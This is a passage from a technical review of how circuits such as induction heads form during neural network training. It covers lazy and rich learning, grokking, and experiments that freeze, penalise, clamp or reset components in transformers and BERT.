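In the second row of the table, $b$ grows by only 27%, and changes in $a$ account for nearly all of the fit. If $b$ stands for a network's features (the internal quantities that its output layer combines), the network has fitted its target using features much like its initial ones. Researchers call this lazy learning. In the first row, $b$ grows tenfold, which corresponds to rich learning, where training changes the features substantially.

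A kernel gives a more exact definition. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_p \eta_p\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\, \frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

The sum runs over all weights $\theta_p$, each with its own learning rate $\eta_p$. Under lazy learning this kernel hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. If the two-factor model computes $f(x)=abx$, its kernel is $(rb^2+sa^2)\,xx'$. This kernel grows a hundredfold in the first row and 2.2-fold in the second.

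With only two numbers, it makes no difference which factor is the fast one, because swapping them gives a mirror image of the same run. In a real network it does matter, since an early layer can do things that a late one can't. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a slightly larger model that shows this. It replaces $b$ with a list of weights $w$, one for each input coordinate:

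$$f(x) = a\,w^{\top}x, \qquad \delta = \eta_w a^2 - \eta_a \|w\|^2$$

Here $\eta_a$ and $\eta_w$ are the two learning rates. The conserved quantity $\delta$ is the one derived above, multiplied by both rates. Since $w$ has a direction as well as a length, the model has to turn $w$ towards the right answer as well as get the size right. Its behaviour depends on $\delta$:

- When $\delta$ is large and positive, the early weights $w$ learn faster, which Kunin and colleagues call an upstream initialisation. They turn quickly to the right direction, and the kernel stays almost constant, so learning is lazy.
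- When $\delta$ is zero, the two layers are balanced and learning is rich. From a small start, $w$ turns first and the output grows afterwards.
- When $\delta$ is large and negative, the late weight $a$ learns faster, a downstream initialisation. The model first fits as much as it can along the direction in which $w$ happens to point, and only later does $w$ turn.

The delay in the downstream case can be very long. Let $\phi$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the right direction. With both rates and the length of the target set to 1, the early fit takes a time of order $1/|\delta|$, and then

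$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} \approx \frac{\phi\,(1-\phi^2)}{|\delta|}$$

For $\delta=-10$, the early fit takes about 0.1 units of time, while $\phi$ takes about 30 units to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. For $\delta=-100$, the times are about 0.01 and 300. A ten times larger imbalance therefore makes the rise in $\phi$ take a hundred times longer relative to the early fit.

This isn't yet grokking, because the training loss also stays high until $w$ turns. A single neuron pointing the wrong way can't fit general training data, but a wide network may fit all its training examples by adjusting the output weights alone. No error then remains to turn the early weights, and Kunin and colleagues find that such a network stays lazy. This matches the fast decoders of Liu and colleagues, which memorised and then stopped improving.

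### Why faster early layers help when neurons are non-linear

In the linear model, an upstream start is lazy. Kunin and colleagues show that linear networks in general learn features rapidly only from balanced starts. ReLU networks behave differently because the direction of a neuron's incoming weights determines which inputs activate it. These directions turn very quickly from an upstream start with small overall weights, so many neurons switch on or off for many inputs even though the weights have moved only a short distance. With a downstream start, the directions stay the same, so the same inputs keep activating the same neurons and only the strength of each neuron changes.

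To test this, they trained a wide two-layer ReLU network to imitate a narrow one on inputs with 100 coordinates. They varied the overall size of the starting weights and the balance between the layers. The test loss was lowest with small starting weights and an upstream balance.

They also report that upstream initialisations reduced the time to grokking in modular arithmetic, which agrees with the earlier experiments where faster-learning embeddings led to earlier generalisation. This result is experimental and doesn't follow from the exact solution. The exact solution is possible because the model is restricted to one linear neuron, squared error, gradient flow and inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It closely matched simulated gradient flow, as expected, but it doesn't cover Adam or weight decay, which most grokking experiments use.

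### Grokking as a late change from lazy to rich

If a network fits its training data lazily and learns features later, it will generalise late. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose this as an explanation of grokking. They argue that the delay needs three conditions:

1. The network's initial features suit the task badly. In terms of the kernel, the directions that it learns fastest don't line up with the correct labels.
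2. The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but small enough that a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low test loss.
3. The network starts out lazy, so it doesn't learn better features at once.

The first two conditions explain why lazy learning doesn't always cause grokking. If the initial features suit the task, the lazy solution generalises immediately, and if there are too few examples, no later change will make the network generalise.

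The third condition is the easiest to manipulate. Starting with smaller weights, scaling down the network's output or scaling up the targets all make a network less lazy. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, credits Kumar and colleagues with showing that such changes remove the delay in several settings. Their experiments cover handwritten digits, one-layer transformers and networks that imitate other networks. Because these experiments intervene on training, they support the explanation better than a correlation would. However, they change the scale of the whole network or its targets, so they can't show that one particular component was too slow.

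The explanation also requires something to keep the features changing after the training loss reaches its minimum. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift along the set of weights that fit the data perfectly. Weight decay can trigger or speed up this drift, and without weight decay the change tends to come much later and less sharply. Musat's simulated network is an extreme example, because weight decay alone improved its embeddings.

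*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that many studies have found a correlation between weight size and grokking, but that the causal relationship remains unclear. One possible reason, based on the two-factor model, is that shrinking one layer changes both the overall scale of the weights and the balance between layers, and each can affect laziness.

### Induction heads with some of the matrices fixed

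An induction circuit has too many interacting matrices to solve exactly, so theorists fix some of them or train them one at a time. Muşat and colleagues summarise two early analyses that did this. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues treated weight matrices as associative memories and showed how an induction head can emerge in three steps of gradient descent. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), Nichani, Damian and Lee proved that a two-layer transformer trained in stages can learn to predict Markov chains from its input sequence.

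A short calculation shows why so few steps can be enough when the inputs to a matrix are fixed. Suppose a matrix $W$ should turn each input vector $u_i$ into an output vector $v_i$, and the input vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Then

$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^{\top} \qquad\text{gives}\qquad W u_j = v_j$$

With squared error and $W$ starting at zero, the negative gradient for example $i$ is $v_i u_i^{\top}$. If the vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular, one step over all the examples with a large enough learning rate stores every pair. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular, so fixed random embeddings come close to meeting this condition. If the $u_i$ were also training, they would move and the stored pairs would go out of date.

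Staged training makes such proofs manageable because only one part of the network trains in each stage, but it also means that the theorist chooses the order of learning. Such a proof shows that gradient descent can build the circuit in that order, not that ordinary training does. In the three-factor toy model, the plateau came from all the factors being small at the same time, which suggests that the difference between staged and ordinary training matters.

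### The time to learn from a longer sequence

Muşat and colleagues instead update all the trainable matrices of their simplified transformer together. With vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 for $D=16$, but training can change only the 19 quantities mentioned earlier.

The proof uses a symmetry of the data. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way leaves the distribution of training examples unchanged, so the average gradient can't favour any direction. Each block of a weight matrix that links items or labels to each other must therefore be a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number describes it. Blocks that link positions to each other need two numbers, because the data also contain a fixed relation between an item's position and its label's position. Blocks that link positions to items or labels stay at zero. The weights start at zero, so they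 have this structure from the first step.

The order and speed of learning come from the version with only three trainable strengths. Call them $\alpha$ for previous-token attention, $\beta$ for matching and $\gamma$ for copying. For a long sequence of $N$ pairs, their equations become approximately

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma\, e^{\alpha}}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

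as long as attention is still spread over most of the sequence. Copying comes first because its speed depends on $1/N$ and the others' on $1/N^2$. The last equation implies $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$, so previous-token attention lags behind matching early on. It also resembles the conserved quantity of the two-factor model, since the strength of one part fixes the strength of the other.

Muşat and colleagues define a part as having emerged when its strength reaches 0.5. In this approximation, with $N$ pairs, copying takes about $0.69N$ units of time to emerge, matching takes about $0.96N^2$ and previous-token attention takes about $1.7N^2$. For 100 pairs, these times are roughly 70, 9,600 and 17,000 units.

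By this definition, an induction head emerges before it is useful. With 100 pairs, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the final position gives only 0.504% of its attention to the correct label, compared with 0.5% if it attended to everything equally. In the approximate equations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ go to infinity at a time of about $2.5N^2$ units, which is a better estimate of when the loss drops. So the theorem gives the right dependence on sequence length, but it predicts when rapid growth starts rather than when the circuit works.

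Muşat and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about weights and learning times on different models. They trained a more ordinary two-layer transformer, with separate query, key, value and output matrices and trainable embeddings, for 300 steps with AdamW. Its final weights showed the three expected patterns, with some noise. Training the simplified transformer on random samples also produced weights with the predicted structure. They compared the predicted learning times only with those of a model confined to the three strengths, and lowered the threshold for the two attention steps to 0.1 to separate them more clearly. Ordinary transformers may therefore learn the parts in a different order or take a different length of time.

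The model uses a single matrix $M$ in place of the product of the query and key weights, a simplification that has a particularly large effect on timing. In an ordinary head, the query and key weights are separate factors, like $a$ and $b$, and if both start at zero, neither gets a gradient. A merged matrix can leave zero immediately, so merging removes one possible source of a plateau.

### Three induction circuits in one network

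*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* extends this approach to more layers, more heads and a wider class of tasks. It also merges the query and key weights. Only the merged query-key matrices and the final output matrix are trained. The embeddings are fixed and perpendicular, and each head's value and output weights are a fixed map that writes into its own part of the residual stream.

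The proof again uses symmetry. Some tokens come in pairs that often occur together, and swapping one pair with another leaves the data unchanged. The average gradient is therefore built from only a few basic operations on tokens, such as matching a token with itself or with its partner, and similar operations on positions. If a network's initial weights are built from these operations, they stay that way throughout training. A network with two layers of one head each has 28 possible directions, but only four grew appreciably in training. Three of them are the parts of an induction head, and the fourth lets the network recall a token's usual partner from memory.

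To test these roles, the researchers removed all but a few directions from a trained network. The full network correctly answered 77% of questions that required looking back in the sequence. It answered 75% of them with only the three induction directions, and at most 5% with any two of the three. With only the recall direction, it answered 99% of the questions that required memory and 1% of the others.

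Recall and induction also compete for the error signal. If a fraction $f_r$ of the tokens is too rare to memorise, and the other tokens have an unusual partner with frequency $f_v$, full recall reduces the gradient for induction to a fraction

$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

of its former size. With 20% rare tokens and 10% unusual partners, induction gets 28% of the gradient it would otherwise have. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many others, the gradient for induction is about $b$ times as large. The first result assumes a very large vocabulary, and also that the query's usual partner doesn't turn up elsewhere in the sequence. In the experiments, which had only 16 common tokens, it sometimes did.

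A network with three layers can form an induction circuit in any two of them. To find out which pair forms it, the researchers varied the starting strengths of two matching steps. One lets the second layer use records from the first, and the other lets the third layer use records from the second. They set all other strengths to zero and ran several thousand random starts.

| Layers in the circuit | Starting conditions that favour it |
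|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Both matching steps start strong |
| 1 and 3 | The matching step between layers 1 and 2 starts strong, though this circuit doesn't use it |
| 2 and 3 | The matching step between layers 2 and 3 starts strong |

Only the third circuit behaves as expected, winning when its own parts start strong. The researchers suggest that the first two circuits help each other, because both need a previous-token head in layer 1, while the third competes with both. A strong start for the third may hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and allow the one in layers 1 and 2 to win. If so, freezing or clamping a component could speed up a circuit that doesn't contain it by weakening a competing circuit.

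This map covers only training in which the program removed any change outside seven chosen strengths after every step, so no other solution could appear. The evidence from less restricted training concerns the final weights. In the two-layer network, weights that started elsewhere moved towards the predicted directions, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. In a five-layer network trained with AdamW to chain two look-ups, keeping only the predicted directions changed accuracy from 94% to 95%. Keeping just seven of these directions gave 92%, but keeping just the four that make up the textbook circuit gave 59%. Supplying a network with the textbook circuit alone may therefore leave out some of what training would have built.

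The theory fixes the value and output weights, which limits what it can show about ordinary training. In the model, the query and key weights learn to undo whatever fixed map the earlier head applies, whereas in the Frozen-QK networks of Dong and colleagues, the query and key weights were fixed and the other weights adapted to them. When both sets of weights can learn, the adaptation could be split between them in many ways, and neither the theorem nor the Frozen-QK result determines which split occurs.

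## Suppressing or resetting a component while a language model trains

Singh and colleagues could clamp a head's attention because each of their training sequences has one correct position to read from. Ordinary text doesn't, because a model may predict the next word from grammar, from memory or from an earlier repetition. An experimenter therefore can't specify where a given head should attend at every position. Using attention patterns from a reference model, as Zucchet and colleagues did, avoids that problem but replaces every head's pattern at once. Most interventions on models training on natural text are less precise, and alter the architecture, penalise one kind of attention, withhold part of the training signal or return some weights to random values.

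### Blending each key with the previous one

Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head blends every token's key with the preceding token's key, in a proportion the head learns. In a head that uses only the preceding key, the "0" in "A 0 B 1 A" has the key of "A", so the final "A" can match it directly. Training can therefore turn a few heads into induction heads and leave the rest unchanged.

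In-context learning then improved even in one-layer models, and sooner in deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in the same text. They had predicted this result, assuming that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. If induction heads were only one of several major sources, only part of the improvement should have come early, and the rest at the usual time.

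A blended key helps any head that has to recognise two neighbouring tokens, such as the two halves of a split word, so the result doesn't isolate induction heads. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as only medium, even for small models. They caution that large models, where the change made less difference, may have additional mechanisms or switch mechanisms later in training.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) describes another change to attention, designed to help models learn induction heads faster. It reports better language modelling in experiments that include models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters. The 19-billion-parameter model is the largest in any of these interventions, while the suppression and reset experiments use models with at most 2.8 billion. However, the aim was to build a better language model, and better predictions alone don't show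 that earlier induction heads caused the improvement.

### Penalising attention between related words

BERT is a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations; for example, "nests" attends to "ugly", the adjective describing it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this syntactic attention structure. In ordinary training it appeared abruptly, and the model's scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards. The loss fell steeply over the same 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

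That order suggests that syntactic attention makes grammatical ability possible. But across random seeds, models with more of it were no better, so the observational evidence was mixed. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$D(i)$ contains the words that an automatic parser marks as grammatically dependent on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between word $i$ and a given dependent. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it.

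The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, which each model attempts after further training. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, so guessing scores 50%.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
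| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

(The paper equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens, but batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens make it 13 billion.)

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is rather strong for a fall from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that the penalised model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs. Extra syntactic attention didn't help with grammar, and it did a lot of damage elsewhere.

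A permanent penalty also conflates attention's role during development with its role in the finished model. If "nests" still can't attend to "ugly" at the end of training, the model lacks information it could use at that point, whether or not that attention mattered earlier. Lifting the penalty partway through is a better test of development, because it no longer restricts attention in the finished model.

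With the penalty on, the loss had an early drop of its own at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention, perhaps one that treats the text more like an unordered bag of words. What happened after they lifted the penalty depended on whether this drop had begun:

- Lifting it well before the drop let syntactic attention form sooner and more strongly than usual. After a 3,000-step penalty, the loss was slightly but significantly lower at step 100,000. The GLUE and BLiMP scores were not significantly better, and the advantages faded with longer training.
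- Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models on every measure.
- Lifting it after the drop did less harm, but the usual spike in syntactic attention never came and the loss stayed higher than normal.

Late release leaves less time for normal training, so they also compared models 50,000 steps after release and found the same pattern. This looks like a critical period, a stage after which the network can no longer acquire the structure. However, the harm from switching during the drop may have a more general cause, because any sudden change to the loss might be damaging while the network is changing quickly. Penalising attention between random pairs of words for the same length of time would show how much of the harm is specific to syntax.

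### Failed attempts to suppress induction heads directly

A similar penalty did not work on induction heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) first penalised the attention pattern that defines these heads, in which a repeated token attends to the token that followed its first occurrence. They computed the penalty on sequences of random tokens, and the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text.

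They then computed the penalty on the training text itself. The pattern weakened in both settings, but the model could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to read from one position further along. Presumably this works because previous-token heads copy each token into the position after it, so the token to be copied is also available there. If induction heads are identified by where they attend, they can therefore disappear from the measurements while the network still performs the same task.

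Resetting the heads also failed. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters and gave new random weights to any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. The model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's records for those heads, training stalled and the scores of all the heads rose. Copying still helped the model predict the text, so training kept rebuilding the heads.

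### Taking copying out of the loss

They therefore changed the reward. Their method, Hapax, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It removes a position from the loss if an induction head could have predicted the token there from an earlier copy of the same pair. Position $j$ drops out when

$$(x_{j-1}, x_j) = (x_{i-1}, x_i) \quad \text{for some earlier } i$$

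For example, after "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, a later "Dursley" following "Mrs" no longer counts, but it stays in the input, where the model can use it to predict other words.

The main models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. At step 5,000, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the Hapax model with 13.3%. A control model that excluded the same number of positions, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which positions Hapax excluded rather than how many. By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

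Induction heads became rarer and weaker but did not vanish. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached 80% on the induction-pattern score, most of them suddenly. Only one head did so in the Hapax model, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Of the ten highest-scoring Hapax heads, six lowered the probability of the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

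Hapax penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it, which probably explains those six heads. If "Mrs" has occurred before and the next word still counts towards the loss, that word can't be one that followed "Mrs" earlier, because the rule would have excluded it. Copying is therefore wrong at every position that counts, and a head that finds the earlier continuation is useful for ruling it out. The network can lower its loss by keeping the matching half of the induction circuit and reversing the copying half.

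Şahin and colleagues suggest that matching may also persist because some random heads are biased towards it before training. They inserted the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, which contained records of preceding tokens, into the untrained model. The highest score for the induction pattern rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest at the end of ordinary training. Head 3 in the network of Singh and colleagues similarly began with an advantage over competing heads.

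### In-context learning with weaker induction heads

To test whether in-context learning survived, Şahin and colleagues used prompts with five solved examples followed by a question. Accuracy fell sharply on extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the question. For example, accuracy at picking the first of three listed words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%. In abstractive tasks, the answer isn't in the question, as when "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" calls for "Cairo". The table gives average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts whose five examples never contain the right answer.

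| Kind of task | Ordinary model | Hapax | Ordinary model, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and sequences | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering sentences | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
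| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the correct answer from the examples stops a model from scoring well by repeating a label it has just seen, but it also favours a model that has learned not to repeat. Judging whether a review is positive or negative is an extreme case because there are only two labels. All five examples must have the wrong one, so avoiding repetition gives the right answer without any understanding of the review. Under exclusion, Hapax scored 36.8% on this task and the ordinary model scored 2.7%.

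The word-form and translation tasks are more informative, because their answers rarely appear in the examples and exclusion hardly changes the scores. Hapax did better on both. This may be because its loss averages over fewer positions, all requiring something other than copying, so each has more influence on training.

The result also held in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which scored 25.2% with ordinary prompts after Hapax training and 23.0% after ordinary training. Two more seeds at 1 billion parameters, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed similar patterns. A stricter version of Hapax, which also excludes near-matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. A model trained this way scored only 10.9% on the abstractive tasks with ordinary prompts. Şahin and colleagues warn that so much masking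 may discard useful training signal unrelated to copying, so this lower score isn't clear evidence that induction heads matter.

This kind of in-context learning therefore does not require the sudden formation of strong induction heads. It may still need some induction heads, because every version of Hapax left a few heads with at least part of the pattern.

This changes how to read the blended-key experiment. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, this measure jumped early in training, but under Hapax it got worse over time even as the model learned abstractive tasks. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that copying could predict, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too. The shift that Olsson and colleagues saw when they altered the keys was therefore probably mostly in the ability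 to copy.

### Changing which examples count

In 2026, researchers adjusted the training signal more finely, in much smaller models. According to Şahin and colleagues, Wang and Murfet (2026) could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads by weighting some tokens more heavily than others while training a language model with 3 million parameters.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular head in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. A small share of examples had much of the influence, and examples that mattered for one induction head tended to matter for others. In one run, the researchers blocked the gradient from a random 95% of examples, and the induction scores still rose noticeably. This agrees with the random control for Hapax. A network can form induction heads from a fraction of its usual training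 signal if that fraction still rewards copying.

### Resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps

Resetting induction heads failed because training rebuilt them. Resetting embeddings is meant to change how the other layers learn. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer RoBERTa model on English text for 125,000 updates. Every 1,000 updates, they replaced the token embeddings with new random values and reset the optimiser's records and learning rate for them. The other layers trained without interruption.

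A small calculation suggests what this does to circuits. Suppose a later layer has memorised that token $A$ goes with output $v$, using the weights $W = v\,e_A^{\top}$, where $e_A$ is the embedding of $A$ and has length 1. After a reset, $A$ has an unrelated vector $e_A'$, and the layer computes

$$W e_A' = (e_A \cdot e_A')\, v$$

In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two unrelated vectors of length 1 is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, so the memory is nearly gone. A reset does much less damage to a circuit that compares two tokens, because that circuit needs only a high score for $e_a \cdot e_b$ when the tokens are equal and a low one when they differ. Any table of random vectors provides this, with scores of 1 and about 0.04. Changes to the layers that suit one particular table stop helping at the next reset, so the changes that build up are those that work with every table.

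A frozen random table wouldn't have this effect. Its vectors never change, so the layers can safely memorise something about each one.

The calculation leaves out the 1,000 updates between resets, during which the table also learns. A new table can move towards the directions the later layers already use, so those layers may keep some memories and recover them after each reset. The procedure certainly favours layers for which training can quickly find a good table.

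Chen and colleagues tested this by moving the model to new languages. They trained a new embedding table on only 5 million tokens of the new language, keeping the other layers frozen. Separately, they trained the other layers on an English task with the English embedding table frozen, then combined the new embedding table with the task-trained layers. The first step resembles Zhong and Andreas's embedding-only training, except that the frozen layers were already trained instead of random.

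| Test | Languages | Ordinary pretraining | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 14 | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| MLQA, finding answers in a passage (F1 score) | 6 | 34.3 | 43.4 |
| XQuAD, finding answers in a passage (F1 score) | 10 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

The benefit was largest for languages unlike English. On XNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 59.7% in Thai but fell from 65.8% to 62.8% in Vietnamese. The model with resets also learned the new languages faster, averaging 57.8% after 5,000 updates, compared with 37.2% for the ordinary model. In English, resetting lowered scores slightly, by 1.0 percentage point on XNLI and 0.6 points on MLQA.

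Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary layers rely on shortcuts tied to a particular set of embeddings, which a new table can't reproduce from so little text. This fits the calculation above, but the scores measure how easily the layers can work with a new table and don't identify any circuit. With plenty of text in the new language, ordinary models also adapt well.

### Circuits that work for tokens the network has never seen

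*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a network depends on particular token vectors. The researchers replaced a token's embedding with a random vector and checked whether the network could still do its task from context, an ability they call structural in-context learning. People have this ability too. For example, they can tell that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

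Published checkpoints of BERT models could tell nouns from adjectives by sentence context alone early in training, but later ones could not. Anand and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using the activations in layer 7, then tested it on sentences of the form "The ... is ..." with random vectors in the gaps. Its accuracy rose early in BERT's training and fell to chance by the end. Over the same period, the models came to rely more on what they had memorised about each word.

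This part only involved observation. For the intervention, they trained a small BERT-style network on an artificial language with 10,000 nouns and adjectives, 10% of which could be either. The network had to work out whether a word was acting as a noun or an adjective, then copy words in an order that depended on the word's role. With ordinary training, accuracy on unseen random vectors peaked early and fell to zero, even in runs where the network still used context for familiar words. With resets every 1,000 steps, that accuracy became nearly perfect, however unevenly the words were distributed. The network could output words it had never seen because it used the same table for embedding and unembedding.

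Resetting the embeddings throughout training prevents a network from storing anything lasting in them, which is a drawback when the context doesn't contain the answer. Anand and colleagues therefore stopped the resets partway through. The network then memorised common words in the usual way but still handled unseen ones almost perfectly. When the resets stopped too early, the network only sometimes kept its ability to handle unseen words. Anand and colleagues chose when to stop by searching over many settings. A penalty on large weights, which earlier work had used to preserve in-context learning, did not preserve it for unseen tokens.

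Temporary resets had a lasting effect even though the embeddings trained normally afterwards, which is good evidence that the resets changed the later layers. The decline under ordinary training is more ambiguous, because the general circuit may have disappeared, or it may have survived and become tuned to the size and direction of trained vectors, which random ones lack. Testing with random vectors that have the same average and spread as the trained ones would help distinguish these explanations.

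Anand and colleagues tested a method related to embedding resets on GPT-2 large, which was already pretrained. They trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, giving about 10% of the tokens in each batch random embeddings and restoring the embedding table to its original values after each step. The model became much better at completing simple logical arguments about an unseen token, with little change on familiar words. Ordinary further training on the same text did not have this effect. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. They did not reset embeddings while pretraining on natural text, and they leave open whether temporary resets would work in large-scale pretraining.

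## Comparing the designs and avoiding false conclusions

Each design tests something slightly different, and its results are easy to overinterpret. If a circuit forms while a component stays frozen at random values, training that component is unnecessary in that setting, but a network trained normally may still use it. For example, any one of the eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' network could learn the task alone, yet the network learned faster with all eight.

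When a circuit fails to form with a component frozen, the component may need training, or its frozen values may obstruct the rest of the network. Dong and colleagues' random transformer solved decimal addition with two frozen layers but failed with eight. Two layers were enough, so the other six must have obstructed the network. Yosinski and colleagues found that an image network with three or more frozen random layers did little better than chance. They noted that the training loss had failed to converge with three such layers, and that other settings might work much better.

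When a circuit fails to form with a component frozen at random values, removing the component helps to show whether the circuit needs what the component learns or the random values got in the way. Because attention heads only add to the residual stream, an experimenter can set one head's output to zero without blocking the output of the others. If the circuit forms with the head removed but not with it frozen, the random values were the problem. If it forms in neither case, the circuit probably needs something that the head learns.

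| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit forms with a component frozen at random values | Training the component is unnecessary in this setting | Whether ordinary training uses it |
| The circuit doesn't form with the component frozen | The component may need to learn | Whether the frozen values obstructed the rest, or the run was too short |
| A transplant shortens the plateau | Lacking the component early on caused some of the delay | Which of its properties helped |
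| A transplant makes no difference | The component may not have caused any delay | Whether the other layers could read its output |
| A clamp shortens the plateau | Learning the clamped step caused some of the delay | Whether other steps caused just as much |
| A higher learning rate for one component brings the circuit forward | The component's speed affects the timing | Whether a higher rate elsewhere would do the same |
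| The circuit's function returns after a penalty or reset | Training still rewards that function | Whether the same heads carry it out |

In the three-factor toy model, clamping one factor cuts the time that the others take to reach 0.5 from 8.1 to 1.7, a 79% reduction. Clamping either of the others has the same effect, because the model treats all three alike. Someone who tested only one factor might easily, and wrongly, conclude that it caused most of the delay.

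### Why induction heads can form with frozen query and key weights

Matching queries to keys is a computation that a network can learn in weights other than the query and key weights. Two earlier results are therefore compatible. Singh and colleagues found that this matching is one of three subcircuits a network has to learn, and Dong and colleagues found induction heads in networks whose query and key weights never changed. The match clamp supplies an attention pattern, whichever weights would otherwise have produced it, while Frozen-QK holds two matrices constant and leaves the network to learn the matching in other weights.

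A network with two tokens, $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$, is enough to show this. Let $M$ be the fixed product of the query and key weights, and let $P$ be the trainable matrix with which the previous-token head records the preceding token. The attention scores are the entries of $MP$, with a row for each current token and a column for each recorded one:

$$P = I:\quad MP = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad P = M^{\top}:\quad MP = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

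In the first case, the current token $a$ scores 2 with a record of $b$ but only 1 with a record of itself, so the head attends to the wrong position. In the second case, $M$ is the same, but each token scores highest with itself.

The embeddings can also learn the matching, as in the random transformer of Zhong and Andreas. When they trained only the unembedding, the network did no better at retrieval than one that replaced attention with a plain running sum. That is what one would expect if the matching has to be learned somewhere. (The unembedding-only network also had less freedom to learn copying, so this isn't a pure test of matching.)

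To study the query and key weights, an experimenter therefore has to prevent other weights from performing the same function. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer with frozen token embeddings from GPT-2. For each query, the network has to find a second item linked to it by a fixed rule, then retrieve that item's partner from 16 pairs in the context. The researchers froze the embeddings to keep the model from "hiding" structure there, so that the size of the queries and keys would limit performance.

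An experimenter could reset the query and key weights of a fully trained network to their starting values to see how much of the matching is learned in those weights during ordinary training. If the network still retrieved correctly, the matching must have been learned in other weights. If it failed, the result would be ambiguous, because the other weights had adapted to the trained query and key weights.

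### The self-transfer control

A transplant can fail because the copied layers don't suit the new task, or because splitting the network separated layers that had come to depend on each other. Yosinski and colleagues found a way to distinguish these two causes.

They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, put new random layers on top and trained those on B. For the control, which they called a "selffer" network, they did the same with the first few layers of the B network. Those layers had already learned task B, so they couldn't be unsuitable for it. The control splits the loss of accuracy into two parts:

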